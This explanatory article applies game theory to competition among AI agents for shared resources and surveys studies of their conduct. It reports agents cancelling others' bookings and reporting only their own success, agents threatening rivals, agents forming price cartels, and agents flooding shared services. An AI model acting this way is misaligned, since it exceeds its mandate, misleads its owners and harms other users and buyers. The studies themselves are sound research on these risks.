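# Aggression and escalation among AI agents that compete for shared resources

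## What counts as aggression between AI agents

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions over time on behalf of an owner. Most of today's agents are large language models with tools, such as a web browser, a payment account or a command line. Some, particularly in pricing and trading, are simpler learning algorithms. As people and firms delegate more tasks, agents with different owners end up competing for the same limited resources, such as appointment slots, computing time and customers. Researchers study whether this competition leads to fighting, threats and waste even when nobody has asked for them. They take their concepts largely from game theory and the study of animal contests, and most of their evidence from simulations.

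Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a simple case in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, call the same online service, which can handle a limited number of requests. Each assistant can send requests as fast as suits its user, or hold back so that the service stays available. If too many don't hold back, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants are anonymous to one another and have no way to agree on rules, and they act too often for users to approve each decision. The everyday meaning of "aggressive" is too loose to settle whether the word applies to an assistant that doesn't hold back.

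### Definitions based on conduct

A shared resource is a limited resource that several agents use, so one agent's use leaves less for the others. Sharing alone does not create a conflict. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in situations where they need a resource that another task already holds. It uses a causal check to establish that the tasks conflict. The new task must succeed when the resource is free, fail or slow down while the other task occupies it, and recover once the other task releases it.

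From here on, aggression means an action that gains or defends a share of a resource by harming a rival, whatever the agent's inner state. The harm must be the means of gaining or defending the share, rather than a side effect. An assistant that gets a rival's account suspended is being aggressive, because it gains only from the rival's loss. Sending too many requests slows rivals down, but it isn't aggression, because the assistant would gain just as much if they were unaffected.

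Biologists use a similar definition. According to *How to Get the Biggest Slice of the Cake*, a comparison of children and other primates, aggression commonly means behaviour that inflicts damage or other unpleasantness on another individual. Researchers who study humans often add that the perpetrator must believe the act will harm its target, which excludes accidents and painful but helpful acts such as dental treatment. That condition is hard to apply to a language model. In *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue for studying agents through what they do, partly because it is difficult to trace a behaviour to particular components of a large model, and partly because behaviour also depends on the agent's memory, tools and surroundings.

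A definition of aggression that leaves out belief can still exclude accidents. Xie and colleagues report separate figures for outcomes and for deliberate interference. The first covers cases where the agent finished its task and the other task failed. For the second, another model judged whether interference was deliberate from the full record of the agent's actions. "Deliberate" here means that the record shows an intervention aimed at the contested resource, which leaves open whether the agent wanted anything.

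Escalation is a sequence in which each side answers the other with a costlier or more harmful action, so a single attack is not yet escalation. Brinkmanship means pressing a rival to yield by raising the risk of an outcome that is bad for both. An assistant would be practising it if it pushed its request rate ever closer to the point where the service shuts everyone out, and eased off only when the others did. (Game theorists model such standoffs with the games of chicken and hawk-dove.)

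### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Shared resources probably fail most often through overuse without hostility. Biologists distinguish scramble competition, in which each individual takes as much as it can, from contest competition, in which individuals challenge each other for access. *The Evolution of Prosocial and Antisocial Competitive Behavior* uses birds feeding on a wheat field as an example of scramble competition. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other means of coordinating, they set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, and in one run 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of five agents sharing a server with 20 units of computing power. If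 each requests 8 units, the total is 40, and the server throttles even though no agent has attacked another, leaving each with 8 × (20/40)² = 2 units. Each could have received 4 units if all five had requested only that much.

Everyday services face the same problem. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town and later cancels all but one. British restaurants already have trouble managing automated reservation requests, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026), although this isn't evidence of hoarding.

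Attacks on rivals differ because the attacker gains through the rival's loss. In one ClashBench run, Qwen3.8-Max had to book an eight-seat room, found that the only suitable one was reserved for a recurring team meeting, cancelled the meeting and reported only that the booking was done. Across 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the agent completed its own task at the expense of the existing one in 44.5% of runs and interfered deliberately in 57.1%. Agents interfered in 68.5% of the runs in which they had explicitly recognised the conflict, so failure to notice it does not explain the interference. However, Xie and colleagues built a conflict into every case, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. The victim was also an existing task that could not retaliate, so the test can detect attacks but not escalation.

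Threats that are never carried out are harder to observe. A threat can aim to stop a rival from acting (deterrence) or to make it change course (compellence). Either kind leaves no damage if it works, so a count of attacks would miss it. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes Claude agents that threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending businesses. Those threats belong in any account of how the agents divided the market, whether or not anyone acted on them.

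Collusion harms outsiders, though it can look like the opposite of aggression because the competitors get along. Hammond and colleagues describe it as generally secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) gives the example of bid suppression, in which bidders hold off so that a partner can win at a lower price. When Anthropic put between three and eight agents into a pricing game and gave them a private channel, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. With every direct channel removed, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. This price matching is tacit collusion, meaning prices or bids at a level that favours the competitors without any explicit agreement.

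These outcomes can occur together. The Vending Bench agents that threatened rivals also formed cartels, and sellers may keep a cartel together by threatening anyone who undercuts it. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. By that standard, Anthropic's flooded job queue and a cyberattack are both conflicts. This definition is reasonable for a catalogue of risks, but it does not distinguish crowding from fighting, which probably call for different remedies.

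### Payoffs, equilibrium and repeated play

A payoff is a number that stands for how good an outcome is for one player. Suppose only two assistants, A and B, share the service. In the table below, which uses made-up numbers, the first figure in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A grabs | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by grabbing and 2 by holding back. If B grabs, A gets 1 by grabbing and 0 by holding back. Grabbing is better for A either way, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore grab and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Both grabbing is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. An equilibrium is stable in that sense, but it may not be good for any player.

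The temptation to free-ride is stronger in larger groups. In the public goods game that Willis and colleagues use, each player either contributes one unit or keeps it. The game multiplies the contributions by k and divides the result equally among all n players. With k = 2 and four players, a contributor gives up 1 and gets back 2/4, or 0.5, from its own contribution. With 64 players, it gets back about 0.03. In a group of any size, everyone receives 2 if all players contribute and 1 if none do.

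When the game is repeated, grabbing in one round can affect how the other assistant acts in later rounds. Suppose both assistants follow the rule "hold back until the other grabs, then grab for ever", and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that each puts on the next round relative to the present one. Holding back for ever is worth 2/(1 − γ). Grabbing now brings 3 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + γ/(1 − γ). Holding back is at least as good whenever γ is ½ or more, so restraint can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough. Grabbing in every round is still an equilibrium too, and the theory alone does not determine which one the players will reach.

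Punishment supports restraint in this example, but it also harms a rival. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a norm as the expected conduct, a rule for detecting deviations and a policy for punishing them. *Punish the thief*, a study of how ownership can evolve, describes something similar among animals. Defending a resource is itself an aggressive action that takes time or energy or risks injury, and if defence is likely enough, theft can stop being worthwhile. A readiness to retaliate is therefore not in itself a sign of a problem. The problem starts when retaliation provokes a harsher response instead of deterring the rival.

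Equilibrium is a useful benchmark for language models' behavior but a poor predictor of it, because the models do not reliably play as the theory prescribes. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents tended to cooperate instead of settling into Nash equilibria when their prompts covered several rounds and the game was not zero-sum (one side's gain was not automatically the other's loss). Anthropic saw the reverse in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, where all the agents arrived at the same strategy and defected at the same moment.

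### How an agent comes by its strategy

Agents can learn while they interact by trying actions and shifting towards those that earn reward. This is harder with several learners, because each one's changing behaviour alters the problem the others are trying to solve. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the naive approach, in which each agent treats the others as part of the environment, from Advantage Alignment, a method that takes the others' learning into account and that trained language-model agents to cooperate strategically.

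Most deployed assistants are models that have finished training and follow a prompt, so their strategy depends on how they read the instruction. Willis and colleagues asked three models to write strategies under either "collective" or "selfish" instructions, then ran each strategy against every possible history of opponents' moves in a short public goods game. GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies cooperated 67% of the time under collective instructions and 9% under selfish ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's strategies cooperated only 39% of the time under the same collective instructions and 14% under the selfish ones. The software around the model also matters. When Xie and colleagues ran the same model on the same case through two different coding tools, the decision about whether to interfere differed in 17.9% of comparisons.

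A prompted model can also show behaviour that its earlier training rewarded. Anthropic attributed the threats and cartels in Vending Bench Arena to business-specific training and to training meant to make Claude resistant to hostile agents. Anderson notes that the behaviour disappeared once Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training.

Strategies can also spread because users copy what works. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, a user compares results with a randomly chosen peer. The better the peer has done, the more likely the user is to adopt the peer's model and instructions. The user never sees the strategy itself. Such a population can become more aggressive even if no agent learns anything and no user wants it to happen.

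### Why separately good agents can fail together

Companies usually train their agents separately and release them into the same world without consulting one another. Stastny and colleagues show that such agents can fail to cooperate even when everyone means well, because each may follow a different but defensible idea of fairness. For example, two agents might have to agree on either an arrangement that gives them 4 and 1 or one that gives them 2 each. An agent trained to maximise the total will hold out for the first (5 against 4), while an agent trained to protect whoever is worst off will hold out for the second (2 against 1). If they can't agree, both get nothing.

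Hammond and colleagues produced a failure of this kind between simulated drivers that were not competing. They trained one version of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on American rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

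Agents with identical training can still clash, because similar agents tend to make the same move at the same time. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a shared code project the same name. Two copies of an assistant working for different users serve separate interests but have nearly the same habits, so they can collide when both users want the same slot. Self-play experiments, in which all the agents run the same model, can therefore miss clashes between different conventions and exaggerate the damage from simultaneous moves.

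A more basic problem is that an assistant that grabs in the payoff table is serving its user faithfully. Hammond and colleagues conclude more generally that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) adds that researchers lack a comprehensive understanding of how training a single agent affects its behaviour among others. It would help if every agent cared about everyone and held back. But an assistant that holds back alone gets 0 while its rival gets 3, which gives its user a strong reason to switch to the rival's model.

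### The question, and what to compare with

Whether competition makes agents aggressive can depend on the baseline used for comparison. Sellers who collude are less aggressive than the competitive equilibrium predicts, which is why buyers object to collusion. In the table above, mutual grabbing wastes half of the best joint total, but this is no worse than ordinary self-interest predicts. If the two assistants disabled each other's accounts and ended up with less than 1 each, they would be doing worse than self-interest predicts, which would be a much stronger finding.

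Willis and colleagues measure welfare on a scale from 0, the lowest total a game allows, to 1, the highest. In their public goods game, welfare is 0 when everybody free-rides. A score near 0 in that game is evidence of selfishness but not of fighting, since players cannot attack a particular rival. Total welfare also doesn't measure how gains are divided among agents. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) raises the possibility that agents for well-resourced users might consistently monopolise scarce slots, which could happen without lowering the total.

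A claim that scarcity causes aggression also needs a comparison with the same agents, under the same instructions, when there is enough for everyone. With the agents and instructions held fixed, the first question is whether scarcer resources, more rivals, longer interactions, or the means to communicate or do harm lead the agents to spend or destroy more through attacks and retaliation than they do when resources are plentiful. The second is whether the extra spending and destruction leave them worse off than they would be at the equilibrium of the game they are playing.

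## When fighting pays in theory

Self-interested agents sometimes fight even at equilibrium. In the 1970s, biologists found a simple way to calculate how often this happens, while trying to explain why animals seldom use their most dangerous weapons on their own kind. Nuclear strategists had already studied the related question of how a side can profit from threatening a fight it does not want.

### Hawks and doves

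Suppose two agents want the same thing, worth V, and each can play hawk or dove. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and a dove backs off if the other agent fights. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets V and the dove gets nothing. Two doves split the prize, for V/2 each. Two hawks fight, and each is equally likely to win V or to get hurt and lose C, for an average of (V − C)/2. The table gives the payoff to the agent named on the left, with numbers for V = 20 and C = 100. The notation follows Jones (2008), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*.

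| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −40 | V = 20 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 10 |

Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, measures V as the advantage of winning over losing. For two birds contesting a territory, V is the difference between breeding there and breeding in the next best place. Scarcity therefore raises V. An appointment slot, for example, has a small V if an equally good one is free an hour later, however much the user needs an appointment.

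Whether hawks do better than doves depends on how many others are hawks. If their share is p, a hawk earns p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V on average and a dove earns (1 − p)V/2. The hawk's advantage is (V − pC)/2, which is positive as long as p is below V/C. When C exceeds V, hawks therefore become more common until they make up V/C of the population, after which doves do better. When C is below V, hawks do better at any share and everyone ends up fighting. The game is then the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, with fighting in place of grabbing.

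With V = 20 and C = 100, the stable share of hawks is 20%, and hawks and doves both average 8. If all were doves, they would average 10. If C falls to 25, fights do a quarter as much harm, but the stable share of hawks rises to 80%. The average payoff for both types then drops to 2, because 64% of meetings are between two hawks, compared with 4% before.

The average payoff at the stable share of hawks is (V/2)(1 − V/C), which shrinks to zero as C falls towards V. Once C is below V, everyone is a hawk, so lowering C further can't add more hawks, and the average payoff, now (V − C)/2, rises again. Contestants therefore do worst when C = V, where every meeting is a fight and every fight destroys as much as the prize is worth.

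Animals that fight suffer the injuries themselves, but a software agent may lose only a little computing time while most of the damage falls on the service it disrupts and its other users. In the next table, V is still 20, and each fight also does 60 units of harm to outsiders, an invented figure.

| Loser's cost C | Hawks | Meetings that are fights | Average payoff | Harm to outsiders per meeting |
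|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 4% | 8 | 2.4 |
| 25 | 80% | 64% | 2 | 38.4 |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 60 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 5 | 60 |

Owners who considered only their own agents' results would prefer the last row to the two above it, although no row is worse for outsiders. The table also suggests that a small penalty for fighting can fail to reduce it. Raising the loser's cost from 10 to 20 changes nobody's behaviour and reduces the agents' payoff to zero. A penalty reduces fighting only when it raises the cost above the value of the prize. In ClashBench, C was close to zero because the victim could not retaliate, so the model predicts the interference that many agents showed.

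### Which strategies last

*The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, which a rare alternative cannot displace once most of the population uses it. If E(A, B) is the payoff to A when it meets B, then strategy I is evolutionarily stable when, for every alternative J, either E(I, I) > E(J, I), or E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J). A rare newcomer meets the established strategy almost every time, so it fails if it does worse in those meetings than the established strategy does. If it does equally well, it may spread by chance, but it will then meet its own kind more often, and it fails if the established strategy does better against it than it does against itself.

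The mixture of 20% hawk and 80% dove passes by the second route. Every strategy earns 8 against it, so newcomers do as well as the mixture at first. But a hawk loses 40 on average against another hawk, while an agent that follows the mixture loses only 8. The mixture also earns 12 against a dove, while another dove earns 10. Hawks and doves therefore each lose ground if they become too common. The mixture can consist of agents that always fight and agents that never do, or of identical agents that each fight a fifth of the time. An observer who saw only the total number of fights could not distinguish between these two populations.

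Stability says nothing about how a population gets there. The usual model is replicator dynamics, in which a strategy spreads at a rate proportional to how far its payoff exceeds the average:

ẋᵢ = xᵢ(wᵢ − w̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population using strategy i, ẋᵢ is the speed at which that share changes, wᵢ is the strategy's current payoff and w̄ is the average payoff. In the first example, when half the population are hawks and half are doves, hawks average −10 and doves 5, so the hawks' share falls. When only 10% are hawks, hawks average 14 and doves 9, so the hawks' share rises. Jones notes that the equation assumes a very large population, since in a small one a rare strategy can vanish by chance.

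Real contestants can also respond to what the other side does. Maynard Smith and Price simulated contests in which an animal could use a conventional tactic (such as wrestling), use a dangerous one (such as biting) or retreat. An animal gained 60 points for winning and lost 100 for a serious injury, and each dangerous move had a 10% chance of causing one. They ran 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies. A "Hawk", which always used dangerous tactics, averaged −19.5 against other Hawks, while a "Mouse", which fled from any danger, averaged 19.5 against them, so a population of Hawks could not last. A "Retaliator" fought conventionally unless attacked and then hit back. Retaliators averaged 29.0 against each other, and Hawks averaged −18.1 against them.

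Peace among Retaliators can break down. Mice, which never hit back, also average 29.0 in a population of Retaliators because nobody attacks them, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once Mice exceed 7% of the population, the advantage passes to a "Prober-Retaliator", which occasionally tries an attack and presses on if it meets no resistance.

Maynard Smith and Price also identified conditions under which all-out fighting would win. If each dangerous move had a 90% chance of causing serious injury, an animal would do better to strike first. Hawk would also be the best strategy if retreating were as bad as being injured, as it might be for an animal that gets only one chance to breed. An AI agent may be in a similar position if it is instructed to treat an unfinished task as total failure, because yielding to a rival is then as bad for it as losing a fight.

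Retaliation can sustain peace but does not guarantee it. Jones traces a simplified game with hawks, doves and retaliators. When the three types started in equal shares, the retaliators died out and the population settled at two-thirds doves and one-third hawks. With the same payoffs but a different starting mixture, the hawks died out, leaving 69% retaliators and 31% doves. When a simulation of AI agents ends in fighting, the result may likewise be due more to the starting conditions than to payoffs that make fighting inevitable.

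### Contests of endurance

Many contests involve no attack. Two agents may each keep retrying a request or rejecting the other's offer until one gives up. Maynard Smith modelled animal displays this way, in a game now called the war of attrition. Each side decides the most time and energy it will spend. The side with the higher limit wins V, but both spend only as much as the loser's limit, because the contest ends when the loser quits.

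No fixed limit is stable. Take V = 20 and suppose every agent stops at a cost of 8. Each wins half its contests and averages 10 − 8 = 2. An agent that holds out slightly longer wins every time and earns nearly 12. If every agent instead stops at 15, each averages 10 − 15 = −5, and an agent that gives up at once does better by earning 0.

The stable rule is to choose the limit at random, with probability density p(x) = (1/V)e^(−x/V). A side that follows this rule has the same small chance of quitting at every moment, however much it has already spent. When V is 20, the chance that the rival quits while each side spends one more unit is about 5%. Spending that unit therefore brings an average gain of about 5% of 20, or 1, which equals the amount spent. Neither side can do better by stopping sooner or later.

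The limits average V, but the contest ends at the lower of the two, so each side spends V/2 on average. Together they spend 20 to win something worth 20, and the expected net gain is zero. In about one contest in seven, each side spends more than the prize is worth. Maynard Smith points out that the contestants need not starve, since V measures only the advantage over losing, but the group would still do better with very short contests. Animals often keep contests short by following a convention, such as letting the first arrival keep the territory.

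Self-interest can therefore explain the waste unless two AI agents together regularly use up more than the prize is worth.

A contestant also has good reason to hide its limit. If announcing a limit carried no penalty, every contestant would announce that it will go on forever. A truthful announcement of a low limit helps the rival, who can simply wait. Maynard Smith found some support for this in an earlier study of Siamese fighting fish, whose contests varied greatly in length and whose winners and losers behaved alike until near the end. An AI agent reveals its limit if it tells its counterpart that it has authority for only three more rounds. A widely used agent that always gives up after ten attempts also reveals its limit, and a rival can learn to make eleven.

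### Chicken and commitment

Whenever C exceeds V, hawk-dove has the same structure as the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. It is an equilibrium for either driver to swerve while the other goes straight, but each does best when the other swerves. A crash is the worst outcome for both. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other will swerve, because the only alternative is to crash.

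*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) applies this idea to bargaining in general. In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer would gain by paying $19,000, so a refusal to go above $16,000 is hard to believe. The buyer can gain by making the option of paying more worse, through an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. Paying $19,000 would then leave the buyer $4,000 worse off than not buying. The seller can see this and has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

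The tactic fails if the seller doesn't know about the bet, can persuade the third party to cancel it, or has made a similar bet. Schelling imagines both sides sending binding final offers by post. If the letters cross, each side has committed itself to a price that the other cannot accept, and the sale falls through even though both wanted it.

AI agents can easily make this mistake. An owner can write "never pay more than $16,000" into an agent's instructions, or enforce the limit more firmly by giving the agent a limited budget. Owners who each see the advantage of a stubborn agent may all deploy one. An agent usually cannot read its rival's instructions, so it has no warning that the rival won't yield, and both agents may have fixed their positions before they exchange a message.

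Threats are also hard to believe, because carrying one out usually hurts the threatener too. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, lists four ways to make such a threat plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up something it will forfeit if it doesn't follow through, leave the victim unsure what the rational response would be, or appear irrational. Maynard Smith and Price noticed something similar to apparent irrationality in animals. The best reply to a Hawk is to retreat, so an animal can gain by looking like one, and some threat displays do resemble uncontrollable rage. But if most of the rage is feigned, opponents do better to call the bluff. They suggest that male elephants in musth, a periodic state of heightened aggression, escape this problem because a dark secretion that other elephants cannot fake runs down their faces. An AI agent can produce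 aggressive language with almost no effort, so on this reasoning rivals should learn to ignore it unless something harder to fake backs it up.

### Threats that leave something to chance

A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would also destroy the person making it. Schelling gives the example of someone in a rowing boat who says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both." The other passenger has little reason to believe this. But if the speaker starts rocking the boat, it might tip over whether or not anyone wants it to, and rowing becomes the safer choice. Schelling calls this the threat that leaves something to chance. The person making it only has to be willing to run some risk of disaster, not to choose it.

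The risk has to be real and partly outside the threatener's control. Schelling compares the brink to a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery on the way down, rather than a cliff edge where one can stand safely and decide whether to jump. In *We haven’t got but one more day*, a study of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019) describe brinkmanship as "a deliberate and controlled loss of control". They argue for using the smallest threat that works, because a threat may fail or be carried out by accident. When the threatened disaster can't be made smaller, threatening only a chance of it reduces the threat.

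How much risk should a side accept? Let w be the value of winning, c the value of conceding now, and d the loss if disaster strikes. Suppose that holding firm leads to disaster with probability p and otherwise to victory. Holding firm is then worth (1 − p)w − pd. It is at least as good as conceding when

(1 − p)w − pd ≥ c, which gives p ≤ (w − c)/(w + d).

The right-hand side is the critical risk, the highest chance of disaster that the party will accept. The table shows how this risk changes with the stakes.

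| | w | c | d | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 5 | 80 | 15% |
| Bigger prize | 40 | 5 | 80 | 29% |
| Better terms for conceding | 20 | 10 | 80 | 10% |
| Worse disaster | 20 | 5 | 280 | 5% |
| Others bear the disaster | 20 | 5 | 0 | 75% |
| Conceding as bad as disaster | 20 | −80 | 80 | 100% |

The last two rows describe the worrying cases for AI agents. An agent should accept very high risks if its owner loses nothing when a service crashes, or if its instructions treat any concession as total failure. Offering a rival better terms for backing down lowers the rival's critical risk without threatening it.

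The formula overstates how much risk is worth taking, because it assumes that the rival gives way whenever disaster doesn't happen. The rival may also hold firm, and then the danger continues into the next round. A 2% risk per round is well below a limit of 15%, but over ten rounds it adds up to an 18% chance of disaster. An agent that compares only the next round's risk with its limit will never stop. Surviving earlier rounds doesn't show that continuing is safe, and Schelling makes the same point about someone who survives a turn of Russian roulette.

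When the sides don't know each other's limits, the one with the higher critical risk may not win, because a side with a low limit may hold on, thinking its rival's is lower still. If each side knew the other's limit, the weaker one could concede at the start, and the side with the higher critical risk would plausibly always win. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* models a nuclear crisis in which the sides lack full information about each other. It reports inconsistencies with earlier analyses, several of which had concluded that the most resolute state prevails.

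Sides can also fight without wanting the prize very much. Schelling describes a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. Suppose that peace is worth 10 to each side, striking first 5, being struck first −5, and a simultaneous attack 0. If the rival has a probability q of attacking by mistake, waiting is worth 10 − 15q and striking is worth 5 − 5q, so striking is better once q exceeds one half. In the version Schelling analyses, where both sides know the chances of a mistake, their fears of each other either add nothing to the original risk or make an attack certain, rather than raising the risk by degrees.

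### What the models assume

Maynard Smith thought game theory suited animals better than people in one respect, because reproductive success provides a single scale for measuring food, injury and delay. Language models have no comparable scale. An experimenter can state payoffs in a prompt, but the model may respond more to the wording than to the numbers.

The models also assume that agents choose independently. In the example with V = 20 and C = 100, agents that each independently fight a fifth of the time have an average payoff of 8. If the agents are instead copies of one model that always make the same choice in the same situation, a hawk always meets another hawk. Each agent still fights a fifth of the time, but the share of meetings in which both fight rises from 4% to 20%, and the average payoff falls to 0. A shared signal that gave the two copies different roles would avoid this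 loss.

The theory's account of commitment also fits language models poorly. Schelling's buyer cannot escape the bet, but a language model can depart from its instructions, and a rival may be able to persuade it to do so. A spending cap enforced by the payment system comes closer to what the theory requires. Evolutionary stability, in turn, applies only if successful strategies spread. Deployed agents do not reproduce, and their strategies change when developers retrain them or users switch agents, which may not happen often enough to bring the population near V/C.

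### Predictions to test

Even so, the models make fairly definite predictions about whether fighting should rise or fall as the stakes change. Agents should fight more over bigger prizes. With the cost of fighting (C) fixed at 100, doubling the prize (V) from 20 to 40 should double the share of hawks to 40% and quadruple fights, from 4% of meetings to 16%. In a contest of endurance, doubling the prize should double what the agents spend. Multiplying both the prize and the cost of fighting by ten should leave the number of fights unchanged. Agents that fight just as hard over trivial prizes as over valuable ones are probably following a habit rather than responding to incentives.

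Increasing the losses from conflict should reduce fighting only if those losses fall on the agent or its owner, and only once they exceed the value of the prize. An experimenter could test this by keeping total losses fixed and shifting them from the agents to bystanders. Purely self-interested agents would fight more after the change, but agents that gave equal weight to everyone's losses would not.

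Without a deadline, contests of endurance should vary widely in length, with the same chance of someone quitting in each round. A deadline should make it harder for a threatened side to stall. Dixit and colleagues note that Kennedy's televised demand of 22 October 1962 set no firm date for the Soviet Union to remove its missiles from Cuba, and that his advisers soon worried about delay. In a private letter five days later, Kennedy demanded an answer within 12 to 24 hours, and Khrushchev agreed the next day. This is weak evidence for deadlines, because Kennedy also promised in the letter not to invade Cuba and to remove American missiles from Turkey. Deadlines also carry a risk, because if both sides lose when time runs out, the final round is a game of chicken, and concessions and breakdowns should both cluster there.

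When only one side can commit and the other can see the commitment, the committed side should win a larger share and there should be fewer fights. When both sides commit at once, or neither can see the other's commitment, bargaining should break down more often than if neither could commit.

Knowing about the rival should matter most when the two sides differ. If one side can bear much less risk than the other and both know it, the weaker side should concede early, and hiding the difference should lead to more disasters. Evidence that a rival hits back should deter attacks. Better information may change little between evenly matched agents, because the hawk-dove equilibrium already assumes that both sides know the payoffs. Even so, both sides fight in 4% of meetings when C is 100 and in 64% when C is 25.

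## Crowding a resource of limited capacity

The hawk-dove game has two agents and one prize, but most shared services have many users and can serve several at once. These services can become overcrowded simply because users misjudge how many others will turn up.

### The El Farol game

The standard model comes from the economist Brian Arthur, who based it on a bar called El Farol in Santa Fe, New Mexico. As *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes it, N people decide each week whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if attendance stays below a limit. They can't consult one another and know only past attendance. Any forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong, because if they all expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is crowded. In the version for AI agents, N agents each decide whether to request one of C slots, and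 a round with more than C requests is an overload.

Agents can avoid all acting on the same forecast by choosing at random. Suppose seven agents want two slots and each independently makes a request with probability 2/7, so that requests average two per round. By the binomial formula, nobody makes a request in 9.5% of rounds and one agent does in 26.6%, so at least one slot is empty in about 36% of rounds. Exactly two agents make requests in 31.9% of rounds, and more than two do in the remaining 32%, overloading the system. These overloads occur even though average demand matches capacity and no agent acts aggressively.

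Self-interest does not solve the problem. Suppose a slot is worth 1, a request in an overloaded round costs 1, and holding back is worth 0. In one equilibrium, the same two agents request a slot every time and the other five never do. All the capacity is used, but five agents are always left out. If all seven follow the same random rule instead, they request about 26% of the time at equilibrium and gain nothing on average, because if requesting were worth more than holding back, each agent would request more often. *AI-Farol* (2026) cites a similar general result, that the equilibria of the bar game are either unfair or inefficient.

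Coin tosses are independent, but the choices of similar agents may not be. If each agent makes a request with probability p and any two agents' choices have correlation ρ, the variance of total demand is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With seven agents, perfect correlation makes the variance in the number of requests seven times as large, but it does not necessarily make overloads more frequent. If seven copies always make the same choice and request a slot 2/7 of the time, they overload the system in 29% of rounds, slightly less often than independent agents. But each overload then brings seven requests for two slots, and both slots stay empty in the other 71% of rounds.

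### Seven small models and a few slots

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) describes a game of this kind with seven agents and one to six slots. The agents used six small language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, so two agents used the same model. The models date from 2019 to 2023, and the largest has 410 million parameters. Johnson chose them to represent software that runs on a car or a medical device without a reliable internet connection.

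Each model predicted the next number in a string of recent demand figures, such as "3,1,2,4,", and did not reason about the game. A separate program, which knew the capacity, added up the model's probabilities for numbers within that capacity. The sum, f, is the model's forecast probability that there will be room. An agent with disposition p then requested a slot with probability pf + (1 − p)(1 − f). If f is 0.2, a pure follower (p = 1) requests a slot 20% of the time and a pure anti-follower (p = 0) does so 80% of the time.

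Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

1. Identical agents toss independent coins with probability C/N.
2. Identical models adjust their dispositions through a simple form of reinforcement learning.
3. Different models all follow their own forecasts, without learning.
4. Different models start with different dispositions and learn.
5. The agents of level 4 also sense one another's dispositions and form groups.

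With fewer than four slots, level 1 overloaded the system least often and level 2 most often. Levels 4 and 5 also overloaded it often. With four or more slots, levels 4 and 5 did best. The curves crossed when the ratio of capacity to population (C/N) was near 0.5, and runs with 11 and 15 agents supported this. Johnson concludes that this ratio determines whether sophistication helps or harms.

Grouping had a smaller effect, which also changed sign depending on C/N. The seven agents usually split into two opposed groups of three and one loner. If each group moves as a block, independently of the others, the variance of demand is proportional to 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, compared with 7² = 49 for a single herd, so surges in demand are smaller. With 15 agents, grouping cut overloads by 11.9 percentage points when C/N was 0.40 but added 8.9 points when it was 0.67.

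The main crossover may have a simpler explanation than sophistication. Level 1 uses no language-model forecasts. It flips a coin weighted by C/N, so it uses two numbers that the other agents never learn. Johnson also reports that when slots were plentiful, demand at level 5 stayed around three or four instead of rising to fill them. Seven fair coins would produce about the same demand. The table gives overload rates for both kinds of coin, calculated from the binomial formula.

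| Slots (C) | C/N | Coin weighted by C/N | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 35% | 50% |
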